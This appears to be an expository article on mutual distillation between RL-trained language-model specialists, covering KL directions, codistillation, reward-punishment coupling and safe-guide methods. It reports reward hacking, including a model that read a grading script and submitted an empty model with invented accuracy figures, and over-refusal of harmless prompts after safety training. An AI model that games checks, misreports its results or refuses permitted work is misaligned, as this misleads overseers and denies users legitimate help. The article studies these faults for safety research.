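# Mutual distillation between policies trained for different objectives

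## Background: policies, objectives and learning by imitation

Mutual distillation trains two or more models to imitate each other. Each model shifts its predictions toward the others' while all of them continue learning. The method is of interest because AI developers often train several copies of one language model for different goals, such as one copy to solve programming tasks and another to refuse dangerous requests, and then want a single model that does both. Imitation can transfer a skill from one copy to another, but it is less clear how much else it transfers.

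### Policies, rewards and specialists

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the current state. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The actions might be a robot's movements. A language model is also a policy, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or a fragment of one.

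Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts those numbers to raise a score called the reward. If $R(x,y)$ is the reward for answering prompt $x$ with response $y$, the aim is to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big],$$

the average reward over the prompts in a data set $D$ and the responses that the policy itself writes. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common recipe for language models, the model writes several responses to one prompt and a grader scores them. The update then makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and the tokens of below-average responses less likely. Nobody has to show the model a good answer. It keeps whatever scored well, for whatever reason it scored well.

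A specialist is a policy trained, usually by RL, for one objective or domain. Rewards for different domains can have little in common. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave math responses a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. They rewarded chat responses with the score from a separate reward model, and instruction-following responses with the share of constraints they met.

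Training on all the rewards in one run is difficult because every objective updates the same parameters, so the objectives can interfere with each other. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two losses, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. A small step of size $\eta$ against $g_1$ lowers the first loss and changes the second by about $-\eta\,(g_1\cdot g_2)$. If the inner product is negative, the second loss rises, and progress on one goal undoes some of the progress on the other. Cai and colleagues found such conflicts often while training Llama-3.1-8B on maths and chat. They also tried teaching Qwen-2.5-7B the two domains one after the other. The model trained on maths and then chat scored 9.6 points below a chat-only specialist on chat, and the model trained in the reverse order scored 1.3 points below a maths-only specialist on maths. Mixing the domains in every batch did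 not close the gap either. Even a run with 90% maths prompts scored below the maths specialist on maths.

Safety and reasoning can conflict in the same way. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term "safety tax" for the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training, and they reduce it by removing the component of each safety update that opposes the reasoning gradient. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.06 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with this removal and 90.60 without it, so the tax in that setting was small.

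Gradient conflict is probably only part of the mechanism. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports that gradients pointed in broadly the same direction in nine of 16 replicates, and that tasks could still suffer substantial damage in such cases. The evidence against joint training is also mixed. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) started from a 3-billion-parameter model that averaged 25.67 over maths, code and instruction following. Three separate specialists, each tested on its own domain, averaged 32.35, while one model trained with mixed RL averaged 28.96. But in *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one jointly trained model beat three specialists at code repair, terminal work and office automation, with the same total number of updates. Each specialist received only a share of those updates, so the result is more about efficiency than about how good a specialist can eventually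 get. The three tasks are also similar, since all involve an agent working with tools. By contrast, Cai and colleagues observed that maths training usually makes a model's outputs less varied and chat training makes them more varied. It seems plausible that separate training helps when the objectives require different ways of behaving, as competence and safety seem to.

### Distillation and the two directions of KL

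Distillation trains one policy, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced knowledge distillation in its modern form in 2015, and developers used it mainly to compress large networks into small ones. Andrei Rusu and colleagues applied the idea to RL that same year and called it policy distillation. Spigler (2024) writes in *Proximal Policy Distillation* that compression matters less in RL, and that one use of distillation there was to combine several single-task teachers into one multi-task agent.

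Probabilities make richer lessons than answers do. A teacher that gives one token 60% and another 35% conveys that both are acceptable, which a single sample cannot. To measure how far the student is from the teacher, most methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a teacher $\pi_T$ and a student $\pi_S$ at the same point in a text, the forward KL is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)=\sum_a \pi_T(a)\ln\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_S(a)}$$

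and the reverse KL is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)=\sum_a \pi_S(a)\ln\frac{\pi_S(a)}{\pi_T(a)}.$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two policies agree exactly and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights the sum over actions by the teacher's probabilities, so it penalizes the student for giving low probability to actions the teacher takes. Reverse KL uses the student's probabilities as weights and penalizes the student for taking actions the teacher avoids.

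For example, suppose that on some borderline request a teacher opens its reply with "Sure" or "Sorry" equally often, and with "Hmm" one time in a hundred. Suppose also that the student cannot copy this distribution exactly and can learn only one of two approximations.

| | "Sure" | "Hmm" | "Sorry" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.495 | | |
| Broad student | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
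| Narrow student | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student. The narrow one almost never opens with "Sorry", which adds $0.495\ln(0.495/0.01)\approx 1.93$ to its forward KL, though its surplus on "Sure" offsets part of this. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow student, because the broad one puts a third of its probability on a token that the teacher hardly uses, which adds $0.333\ln(0.333/0.01)\approx 1.17$. A student that always complied and a student that always refused would score equally well under reverse KL, so which of the teacher's two behaviours a student learns depends on where it started. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates the same point by fitting a single bell curve to a two-peaked teacher. Forward KL stretches the curve over both peaks, and reverse KL places it near one of them.

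The direction matters in practice because training stops early, and because a policy trained on its own reward while imitating a peer must trade one objective off against the other. Otherwise it would not matter, since two copies of one model have equal capacity and either could in principle match the other perfectly.

### Who writes the text

A KL term compares two policies at a given point in a text, so it requires a source of text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes three arrangements for supplying it.

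| Method | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on teacher text | The teacher | The text alone |
| Off-policy distillation | The teacher, or another source | Its probabilities for every possible next token |
| On-policy distillation | The student | A score for each token the student wrote |

In supervised fine-tuning the student raises the probability of each token in the teacher's text. Off-policy distillation, in their version, minimises forward KL along the same text. On-policy distillation minimises an estimate of reverse KL along the student's own text,

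$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_S)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\Big[\sum_i \ln\pi_S(y_i\mid y_{<i})-\ln\pi_T(y_i\mid y_{<i})\Big],$$

so a token that the teacher finds less likely than the student does raises the loss. These pairings are conventions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) separates the two choices: on-policy or not depends on whose histories the student trains on, and the teacher can give full probabilities in either case. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for instance, describes on-policy training with the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, because scores for single sampled tokens gave noisy gradients and often unstable training. Single-token scores have another weakness, which Song and Zheng point out. They can tell a student that a token was poor without indicating a better one, and an alternative to which the student gives almost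 no probability receives almost no correction.

The argument for training a student on text it wrote itself is that errors compound. A student trained only on a teacher's flawless solutions has no examples of how to continue after its own first mistake. If it errs at a small rate $\epsilon$ on the teacher's states, its total loss over $T$ steps can grow as $\epsilon T^2$ in the worst case. Training the student on the states it reaches itself improves this worst case if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes.

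In *Distilling Policy Distillation*, Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) compared student-driven and teacher-driven distillation, which they named after the policy that chooses the moves. They used 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds, where an agent moves among walls and rewards on a 20-by-20 board. Student-driven distillation needed on average about a third as many steps to recover the teacher's full performance. Teacher-driven distillation did better only at matching the teacher along the teacher's own paths, which the student would rarely follow in use. This advantage shrank as the teacher became more random, since a random teacher already visits most of the board. Spigler found a smaller advantage for student-driven distillation in richer environments. With students a quarter of the teacher's size, student-driven training reached 94% of the teacher's score on Atari games, against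 86% for teacher-driven training, and the two tied on simulated robots.

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that the common form of the student-driven update is generally not the gradient of any function. With imitation alone and a simple tabular policy, it still converges. Once a reward is added, it can cycle forever, as they showed with a small example in which the teacher can distinguish two states that the student cannot. Adding an extra reward term that penalises the student for reaching states where it will disagree with the teacher restores convergence. Specialists that pursue their own rewards while copying each other also combine reward with imitation, and their teachers change during training.

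### Four ways to combine specialists

In mutual distillation, specialist policies teach each other while they are still training. Co-Evolving Policy Distillation, a 2026 method for language models, alternates this distillation with RL. Each policy is both teacher and student, so its target keeps changing as the others learn.

The more common practice in large models is to train the specialists first, freeze them, and then distil them into another model. In this method, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), the student writes a response and a routing rule decides which specialist scores it. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model with more than ten such teachers, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with twelve. Because the specialists are frozen, they cannot learn from the student or from each other.

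Weight merging creates a new model without any teaching. The developer averages the specialists' parameters or adds up the changes in each one's parameters. The specialists must have the same architecture, and in practice they usually descend from one base model. Merging can also be combined with teaching. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges the weights of five specialists to give the student a good starting point, then uses the same five as the student's teachers.

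A mixture-of-experts network is a single model that contains many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a learned router that sends each token to a few of them. The word "expert" can be confusing because many papers also use it for a whole specialist model.

### The faults that might travel

Specialists acquire faults from their training. The typical fault of a competence specialist is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave models multi-step tasks that involved tools and contained shortcuts. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL directly from a base model, and it exploited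 shortcuts at a rate of 13.9%. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining but afterwards learned mostly from examples. Because all of their training after pretraining differed, RL may not explain the whole gap, but the result is consistent with how RL reinforces any behavior that scores well, including cheating.

A safety specialist tends toward over-refusal, which means declining or hedging on harmless requests, often because they contain alarming words. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal with prompts of this kind. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, safety training raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on safety tests from 51.68 to 98.99, but also raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 4.67% to 47.67%. Adding harmless prompts to the training cut those refusals to 22.33% and lowered the safety score by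 about three points. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes over-refusal to the fact that harmful prompts and prompts that merely look harmful affect the model's parameters in similar ways, so training on one kind also changes how the model responds to the other.

When one of these specialists copies the other through a KL term, it probably copies the faults too, because the term compares probabilities without distinguishing skill from bad habit. Early experiments with one-way distillation support this. Czarnecki and colleagues corrupted a grid-world teacher so that it chose wrongly in a quarter of its states. The intact teacher earned about seven points, but students that fully copied the corrupted one levelled off at two to four. Their reward rose at first, then fell as they learned to reproduce the wrong decisions as well. Students that also received the true reward reached about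 6.5. Spigler damaged Atari teachers until they earned 34% of their original score. Students trained only by student-driven distillation from these teachers reached 46%, and those that also received the game's own reward reached 64%.

In both cases, a trustworthy reward rescued the students. But a competence specialist that hacks learned the fault from its reward, so more of the same reward may strengthen it. Inspecting the text that passes between the models may not help either, given the evidence for subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data that show no sign of it. However, a student that trains on its own writing meets a teacher's fault only in the situations the student reaches, and a hacker and an over-refuser may misbehave on quite different prompts. Most experiments with mutual distillation have measured only capability, so the evidence on these points comes largely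 from one-way distillation, where the teacher stays fixed.

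## What two policies settle on when each imitates the other

Researchers first developed mutual distillation for models trained on the same task. It works well there partly because agreement between two classifiers trained on the same labels is evidence that they are right, so moving a model toward its peer reduces its errors on average. This doesn't carry over to specialists, because a competence specialist and a safety specialist may disagree about a prompt while each does exactly what its reward trained it to do. Imitation then produces a compromise between the two goals, and the losses determine which compromise.

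### Peers that share an objective

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Mutual Learning*, trained pairs of image classifiers side by side, with no finished teacher. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities the two networks give to the possible classes, their losses are

$$L_1=C_1+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_2\,\|\,p_1),\qquad L_2=C_2+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,p_2),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the ordinary penalties for missing the correct label. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a small network called ResNet-32 reached 68.99% accuracy alone. Two copies trained together reached 71.19% and 70.75%. Even a network with 36.5 million parameters gained a little from a peer with half a million, rising from 78.69% to 78.96%.

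It is not obvious why two untrained networks should help each other. Zhang and colleagues argue that the networks' different random starting points lead them to different estimates of which wrong classes are nearly right, and that matching each other's predictions combines those estimates. The labels are essential to this explanation because they guide both networks toward the right answer and stop them from settling on a shared mistake.

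Anil, Pereyra and colleagues tested a similar method, codistillation, on a much larger scale in *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018). Two groups of 128 processors each trained a copy of a language model on web text. The groups periodically exchanged copies of their parameters, which each used to compute the other model's predictions. The pair reached the best error of a single 128-processor run in half as many steps. The gain was large only when the groups trained on different text and nearly vanished when they trained on the same text, so the predictions must have carried information about data that the other model had not seen.

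Codistillation also reduced the random variation between training runs. The predictions of two separately trained copies of an ad-click model differed by 0.029 on average without codistillation and by 0.019 with it. Adding more peers does not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues saw steady gains from larger groups in recognising people across cameras, but *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020) reports mixed results with more than two models.

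Having two networks teach each other may not matter much for final quality. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-32 taught by a large, finished network reached 69.48% accuracy, against 70.73% when the two learned together. Anil and colleagues reproduced roughly that gap, then closed it by using an earlier checkpoint of the teacher that had not overfitted its training images. On web text, they found that training two models first and distilling them afterwards gave about the same error as codistillation, but took 27,000 steps instead of 10,000. So for peers with a shared objective, the main benefit of teaching each other during training may be speed.

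In reinforcement learning, the reward takes the place of the labels. Zhao and Hospedales (2020), in *Robust Domain Randomised Reinforcement Learning through Peer-to-Peer Distillation*, trained two policies on the same simulated robot task under different physical conditions, such as wind, friction and body mass. Each policy minimised its RL loss plus a multiple of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2)$, measured on the states it visited. Across five locomotion tasks, the pairs generally got higher rewards than a single policy trained on all the conditions, and performed better under new ones. As the training conditions grew more varied, the single policy's score in an unfamiliar setting dropped sharply at about half the maximum variation, while the pairs' score held up to much higher levels of variation.

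*Distilled Domain Randomization* (Brosseit, Hahner and colleagues, 2021) compared this method with training each teacher separately and then distilling them all into a student. The separate teachers did as well or better. The comparison was uneven, though, because the peers all had to fit in memory at once, and the locomotion tasks used only a quarter as many peers as separate teachers.

Peers can also become too alike. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Online Policy Distillation with Decision-Attention*, trained three policies on the same Atari game and found that simply averaging the peers' outputs tended to make them converge quickly. To counter this, they added an attention module that gives each policy its own weights over the others. On Breakout, a lone agent scored 442 and the three peers scored between 637 and 660. On Space Invaders, with a different RL algorithm, the lone agent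 scored 2,435 and the peers averaged about 3,200, 72% more than peers with equal weights. If those figures are comparable, the equally weighted peers scored about 1,860, well below the lone agent. That would mean indiscriminate imitation can hurt performance even when the policies share an objective.

*Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to training specialists by giving each policy a different reward. Each policy stays close to a shared policy, which learns to imitate all of them, so the policies do not copy each other directly. One experiment used a grid world of two rooms joined by a corridor, with a different goal location for each task. The shared policy learned to keep the agent moving along the corridor in the direction it was already going, which is useful for every goal.

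The benefit depended on how much the tasks had in common. On eight similar mazes, Distral learned faster and reached higher final scores than all the baselines. On eight laser-tag levels, which differed much more, it was not significantly better than agents trained separately. All of these tasks were at least compatible, in that none rewarded what another punished.

### Two objectives in a one-step choice

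A small calculation makes the specialist case concrete. It is an illustration, and no published system is this simple. Two policies face the same prompt and each chooses one action. They have different rewards, $Q_1(a)$ and $Q_2(a)$, and start from a common base policy $\pi_0$. Policy 1 maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_1}[Q_1(a)]-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_0)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2),$$

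and policy 2 maximises the same expression with the indices 1 and 2 swapped. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly each policy clings to the base, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it clings to its peer.

Without a peer, this is a standard problem in RL. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution, $\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)$, which is the base policy tilted toward actions with high reward. A peer adds a second policy to stay close to. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi_1(a)$ to zero, and writing $b=\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, gives policy 1's best response to a given policy 2:

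$$\ln\pi_1=(1-b)\ln\pi_0+b\ln\pi_2+\frac{Q_1}{\alpha+\beta}+\text{const}.$$

Policy 2 responds to policy 1 in the same way. Substituting its response for $\ln\pi_2$ and collecting the terms in $\ln\pi_1$ gives the point at which neither policy has a reason to move:

$$\ln\pi_1=\ln\pi_0+\frac{Q_1+b\,Q_2}{(\alpha+\beta)(1-b^2)}+\text{const}.$$

The denominator equals $\alpha(1+b)$, so policy 1 settles on exactly the policy it would have reached alone with the weighted average $(Q_1+bQ_2)/(1+b)$ as its reward. Policy 1 never has direct access to $Q_2$, but policy 2's probabilities encode it, so $Q_2$ and any errors in it enter with weight $b$ relative to $Q_1$.

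The same formula explains why mutual distillation works between peers with a shared objective. Suppose both rewards are noisy versions of one true reward, with independent errors of equal size. The weighted average then has 56% of the error variance of either reward alone at $b=0.5$, and approaches 50% as $b$ approaches 1. Averaging does not reduce errors that both rewards share.

Suppose the prompt is a programming task with a flawed automatic test, and each policy can solve the task properly, exploit the test, or refuse. The competence reward, $Q_1=(2,3,0)$, is highest for exploiting the test. The safety reward, $Q_2=(1,-1,2)$, is highest for refusing. The base policy is uniform, and $\alpha=1$ throughout.

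| Training | Competence policy: solve / exploit / refuse | Safety policy: solve / exploit / refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone ($\beta=0$) | 0.26 / 0.71 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.04 / 0.71 |
| Mutual ($\beta=1$) | 0.42 / 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.42 / 0.16 / 0.42 |
| Mutual, very large $\beta$ | 0.45 / 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.45 / 0.27 / 0.27 |
| Mutual ($\beta=1$), safety reward wrongly gives the exploit +1 | 0.30 / 0.59 / 0.11 | 0.29 / 0.41 / 0.29 |

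With $\beta=1$, mutual imitation cuts the competence policy's exploit rate from 0.71 to 0.42 and raises its rate of proper solutions from 0.26 to 0.42, but its refusal rate also rises from 0.04 to 0.16. The safety policy refuses less and solves more, but it exploits the test at a rate of 0.16, up from 0.04. Each policy reduces the other's main fault but picks up some of it. Proper solutions gain most because both rewards rate them fairly highly, while each fault scores poorly under one of them.

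The correction depends on the safety reward scoring the exploit correctly. If the reward mistakenly scores the exploit at +1, the correction is weaker, and the competence policy still exploits 59% of the time. The effect on the safety policy is worse. Trained alone on this mistaken reward, it would exploit 21% of the time and mostly refuse. With the competence policy as its peer, it learns to exploit more often than it takes any other action.

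The result also depends on the direction of the KL term. With reverse KL, the two policies become identical as $\beta$ grows, and each action's probability becomes proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities under the two policies trained alone. A geometric mean is low if either number is low, so this favours actions that both policies give a reasonable probability. Forward KL gives an ordinary average instead. A single student that minimised forward KL to the two policies trained alone, weighted equally, would solve the task with probability 0.26, no more often than either teacher, and would exploit and refuse with probability 0.37 each. The shared policy in Distral is also an ordinary average, which does little harm when the policies being averaged mostly agree.

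When $\alpha=0$, nothing ties the policies to the base. Policy 1's best response is then $\pi_1\propto\pi_2\exp(Q_1/\beta)$, and policy 2 responds with $\pi_2\propto\pi_1\exp(Q_2/\beta)$. Each full round adds $(Q_1+Q_2)/\beta$ to the log-probabilities, so unless there is a tie, the policies keep moving toward always choosing the action with the highest total reward. In the example, the totals are 3, 2 and 2. After five rounds from a uniform start with $\beta=1$, the safety policy solves the task properly 98.7% of the time. With the mistaken safety reward, in which one number is wrong, the totals are 3, 4 and 2, and after five rounds the policy exploits the test 99.3% of the time.

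Teh and colleagues argued in Distral that with a KL term alone, the policies can turn greedy and stop exploring. If one task is easy, all the policies may adopt its solution before they find any reward in the harder tasks. Distral therefore adds an entropy term, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied and has the same effect as a KL term to a uniform base policy. On the mazes, the versions without the entropy term learned faster but finished with lower scores.

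The calculation assumes that each policy finds its exact optimum, that the rewards are fixed, and that the two policies imitate each other on every prompt. In practice, training stops before the optimum, and a network may generalise from one prompt to another in ways that a table of actions doesn't capture. The scale of the rewards is also arbitrary. Doubling every number in $Q_2$ doubles its influence on both policies, so a developer who sets $\beta$ without comparing the two scales has not really chosen a balance between competence and safety. These caveats also apply to language-model methods such as *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation* (2026).

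Policies can also share responses and rewards instead of probabilities. In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), models do this while each keeps its own objective. A policy that scored its peer's responses with its own reward could learn from the peer's discoveries without blending the peer's goals into its own. This would be a drawback for a policy that hacks its reward, because the peer's goals would otherwise correct it.

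### Reward-seeking and pain-avoiding policies

The closest test of this arrangement comes from robotics. In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) trained one policy to seek rewards and another to avoid punishments. Each policy served as the other's reference, a principle they call KL-Coupled Policy Regularization. Unlike researchers who studied peers with a shared objective, they coupled policies that learn from different signals in the same environment, and they measured safety as well as performance.

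The method builds on the MaxPain algorithm, which Elfwing and Seymour introduced in 2017 in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*. Most RL systems treat punishments as negative rewards and add all rewards into one number. Some evidence suggests that brains handle punishment in a separate system, and Elfwing and Seymour asked whether a separate system would also be useful in a robot.

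One reason is the way value estimates spread from one state to another. Standard Q-learning values a state by the best action available there, so a spot beside a wall looks harmless as long as one safe move leads away from it. MaxPain also learns a second value function, for punishments, that assumes the worst action, so predicted punishment spreads outward from the wall. Later versions used neural networks. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (Wang and Uchibe, 2024) replaced the hard maximum and minimum with softer averages. In all of these systems, the two halves learned largely independently, and their values were combined mainly when the robot chose an action.

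KL-Coupled Policy Regularization connects them during learning. Let $Q^+$ be the predicted reward and $Q^-$ the predicted punishment, which is zero or negative. The two policies are

$$\pi_{\text{seek}}\propto\pi_{\text{avoid}}\exp(\eta\,Q^+),\qquad \pi_{\text{avoid}}\propto\pi_{\text{seek}}\exp(\eta\,Q^-).$$

The KL term has weight $1/\eta$, so a small $\eta$ means strong coupling. (Wang and Uchibe allow a different $\eta$ for each side.) The coupling also enters the Bellman updates, the rules by which the value of one state feeds into the value of the state before it. After a step with reward $r^+$ or punishment $r^-$ that leads to state $s'$, the targets for the two value functions are

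$$y^+=r^++\frac{\gamma}{\eta}\ln\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{avoid}}(a'\mid s')\,e^{\eta Q^+(s',a')},$$

$$y^-=r^--\frac{\gamma}{\eta}\ln\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{seek}}(a'\mid s')\,e^{-\eta Q^-(s',a')},$$

where $\gamma$ discounts the future. The reward target is a softened maximum, weighted toward moves that the pain-avoiding policy likes. The punishment target is a softened minimum, weighted toward moves that the reward-seeking policy is likely to make. Dangers on the reward-seeker's usual route therefore count for more than dangers it would rarely meet.

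The policy equations contain no separate base policy, so they correspond to the case $\alpha=0$ in the illustration. Substituting one into the other adds $\eta(Q^++Q^-)$ to the log-probabilities in every round, so the policies should keep sharpening. Wang and Uchibe observed this in a grid world with +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each collision, where the uncorrected version with $\eta=1000$ became overconfident while its value estimates were still poor. The reward-seeking policy settled on shortcuts early, which gave other moves almost no weight in the punishment target, so penalties for those moves failed to propagate. Although the coupling was symmetrical in form, the reward-seeking policy dominated, and the combined agent took the shortcuts without doing enough to avoid the walls.

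Their remedy is to blend each reference policy with a uniform one,

$$\pi_{\text{soft}}=\epsilon\,\pi_{\text{uniform}}+(1-\epsilon)\,\pi,$$

before the other side uses it. This does a similar job to the base policy in the illustration. With four actions and $\epsilon=0.3$, for example, no action's weight in the reference can fall below 0.075, however many rounds have passed, so old conclusions cannot pile up without limit. Over five runs, values of $\epsilon$ between 0.3 and 0.6 gave faster progress toward short routes with few collisions. Softening helped most when the coupling was strong.

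The data also needed balancing, because a policy that avoids pain well has few collisions and so provides few examples for estimating punishment. Wang and Uchibe sort each experience into one of two replay buffers, which store past steps for the learner to sample. A step goes into the punishment buffer if a policy that sought pain would have been relatively likely to take it. In a three-room grid of 36 by 19 squares, separate buffers led to faster learning and fewer collisions than one shared buffer. Under strong coupling, agents with a shared buffer or none often ended up taking shortcuts.

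A simpler experiment uses one-way distillation to isolate each policy's influence on the other. Wang and Uchibe first trained a reward-seeking agent and a pain-avoiding agent separately, then froze both and used each as the reference for a new round of training on the other's signal. As the coupling grew stronger, the reward-seeking policy kept further from obstacles and the pain-avoiding policy moved more toward the goal. The change was gradual, as the weighted average in the illustration would suggest.

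The main test used a simulated wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner in three mazes. The robot received +5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for a collision. Wang and Uchibe compared the coupled method with three others. DQN is a standard algorithm that learns from one combined reward, soft Q-learning is a softened variant of it, and the uncoupled method is their own from 2024, in which the two halves learn separately. Every method learned to reach the goal. DQN took the longest routes and collided most, especially in the maze with three rooms. Soft Q-learning collided less but was slow and cautious. The uncoupled method learned early to avoid collisions and found efficient routes, but its collision rate varied more in the hardest maze. The coupled method learned slightly more slowly at the start, but its collision rates were then steadier than the uncoupled method's, and its routes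 were competitive in length.

These results are encouraging but modest. They are curves averaged over five runs, and the claimed advantage over the uncoupled method is mainly in stability. Wang and Uchibe tuned $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ for the coupled method but reused the best settings from an earlier study for the other methods, which may have favoured the coupled method. The coupling was also weak. The best settings were $\eta=1000$ and $\epsilon=0.6$, so the reference policies were 60% uniform, and a KL divergence of 1 at a single step incurred a penalty of 0.001, compared with 0.5 for a collision.

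The robot test also leaves a gap for anyone interested in language models. The robot chose its moves by mixing the values from both policies, so the test measured their combined behavior, not how timid the reward-seeking policy or how reckless the pain-avoiding one had become when acting alone. The punishment signal was also accurate, since a collision is easy to detect, whereas reward hacking is a problem largely because the corresponding signal is missing or wrong.

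### A fixed guide instead of a peer

In the three-action example, freezing the safety policy makes the competence policy exploit the test less but refuse more. Suppose the safety policy trains alone and then stays fixed while the competence policy imitates it with $\alpha=\beta=1$. The competence policy then exploits the test 27% of the time, compared with 42% under mutual imitation, where the safety policy had itself begun to exploit and so did less to discourage it. But the frozen safety policy still refuses too often, 71% of the time, and this raises the competence policy's refusals from 16% to 27%.

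Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, designed a one-way method, SaGui, that reduces the second effect. They train a safe guide in a simulator where accidents do no damage. The guide receives a cost signal for unsafe events and knows nothing about the eventual task. A student then learns the real task with the guide's help. Its reward at each step is

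$$r_{\text{task}}+\omega\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{guide}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid s)},$$

plus a term that encourages varied behaviour. The sum of the log ratios is, on average, the negative of the reverse KL on the student's own path.

The underlying algorithm already adjusts a penalty on unsafe behaviour according to how safe the current policy is, and SaGui uses the same value for the weight $\omega$. An unsafe student therefore imitates the guide closely. As the student becomes safe, imitation matters less and the task reward dominates, so the student need not keep the guide's habits permanently.

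The guide can also take control. In the version that worked best, the student acts until the first unsafe event in an episode, and the guide acts from then until the episode ends. Much of the data then comes from the guide, so the algorithm reweights each step by how likely the student would have been to take that action, and limits how extreme the weights can become.

Yang and colleagues tested SaGui in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, and ran each experiment with ten random seeds. "Safe" here means the average cost stays below a threshold, so occasional unsafe steps are allowed. Only SaGui and a method called EGPO behaved safely throughout training, and EGPO relied on an expert that already knew the task. When the two methods' students acted without help, only SaGui's was safe. They attribute this to the imitation term, which EGPO lacks. A pre-trained safe policy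 did not stay safe when it was then trained on the task.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time. With a fixed $\omega$, or one that shrank on a set schedule, the student stayed about as safe but learned the task more slowly. When only the student collected data, it broke the safety limit early in training. When only the guide collected data, the student failed to learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task.

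Yang and colleagues also examined excessive caution, the robot's counterpart of over-refusal in language models. An agent that receives only penalties can be safe by hardly moving, so they gave the guide a bonus for the distance it covered at each step. A guide trained without the bonus was also safe, but it explored little of the map, and its student needed more experience before it performed well.

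SaGui's safety guarantee assumes that the simulator and the real task have the same safety-relevant dynamics. The method also needs a cost signal during the real task to determine when to relax $\omega$. If a competence specialist learned a hack that the signal did not register as unsafe, $\omega$ would fall as though the student had become safe, and the task reward would keep reinforcing the hack.

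## Language-model specialists that teach each other during training

Two methods from 2026 apply mutual distillation to language models with different specialities. In Co-Evolving Policy Distillation (CoPD), from April, each specialist scores its peer's writing token by token. In On-Policy Co-Distillation (OPCoD), from June, each specialist writes comments on its peer's answers. Both methods use tasks with checkable answers and aim to make each model good at two domains instead of one.

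### Alternating between reward and imitation

Naibin Gu, Chenxu Yang and colleagues describe the first method in *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation*. They make one copy of a base model, called a branch, for each skill. Each branch has its own prompts and automatic grader. Training alternates between two phases.

In the first phase, each branch does ordinary RL (GRPO) on its own prompts and has no contact with the others. In the second phase, it also writes responses to its peer's prompts, and the peer scores them. Suppose branch $k$ writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x'$ from branch $j$'s data. The token at position $t$ receives the score

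$$\delta_t=\ln\pi_j(y_t\mid x',y_{<t})-\ln\pi_k(y_t\mid x',y_{<t}),$$

which is positive when the peer gives that token a higher probability than the writer did. Branch $k$ multiplies the score by a weight $\beta_k$ and uses it as the token's advantage, the number that tells an RL update how far to raise or lower the token's probability. The score is the per-token loss of ordinary on-policy distillation with its sign flipped, so the update pulls the branch toward its peer. RL on the branch's own prompts continues during this phase, in the same batches. After the last cycle, Gu and colleagues merge the branches' weights into one model.

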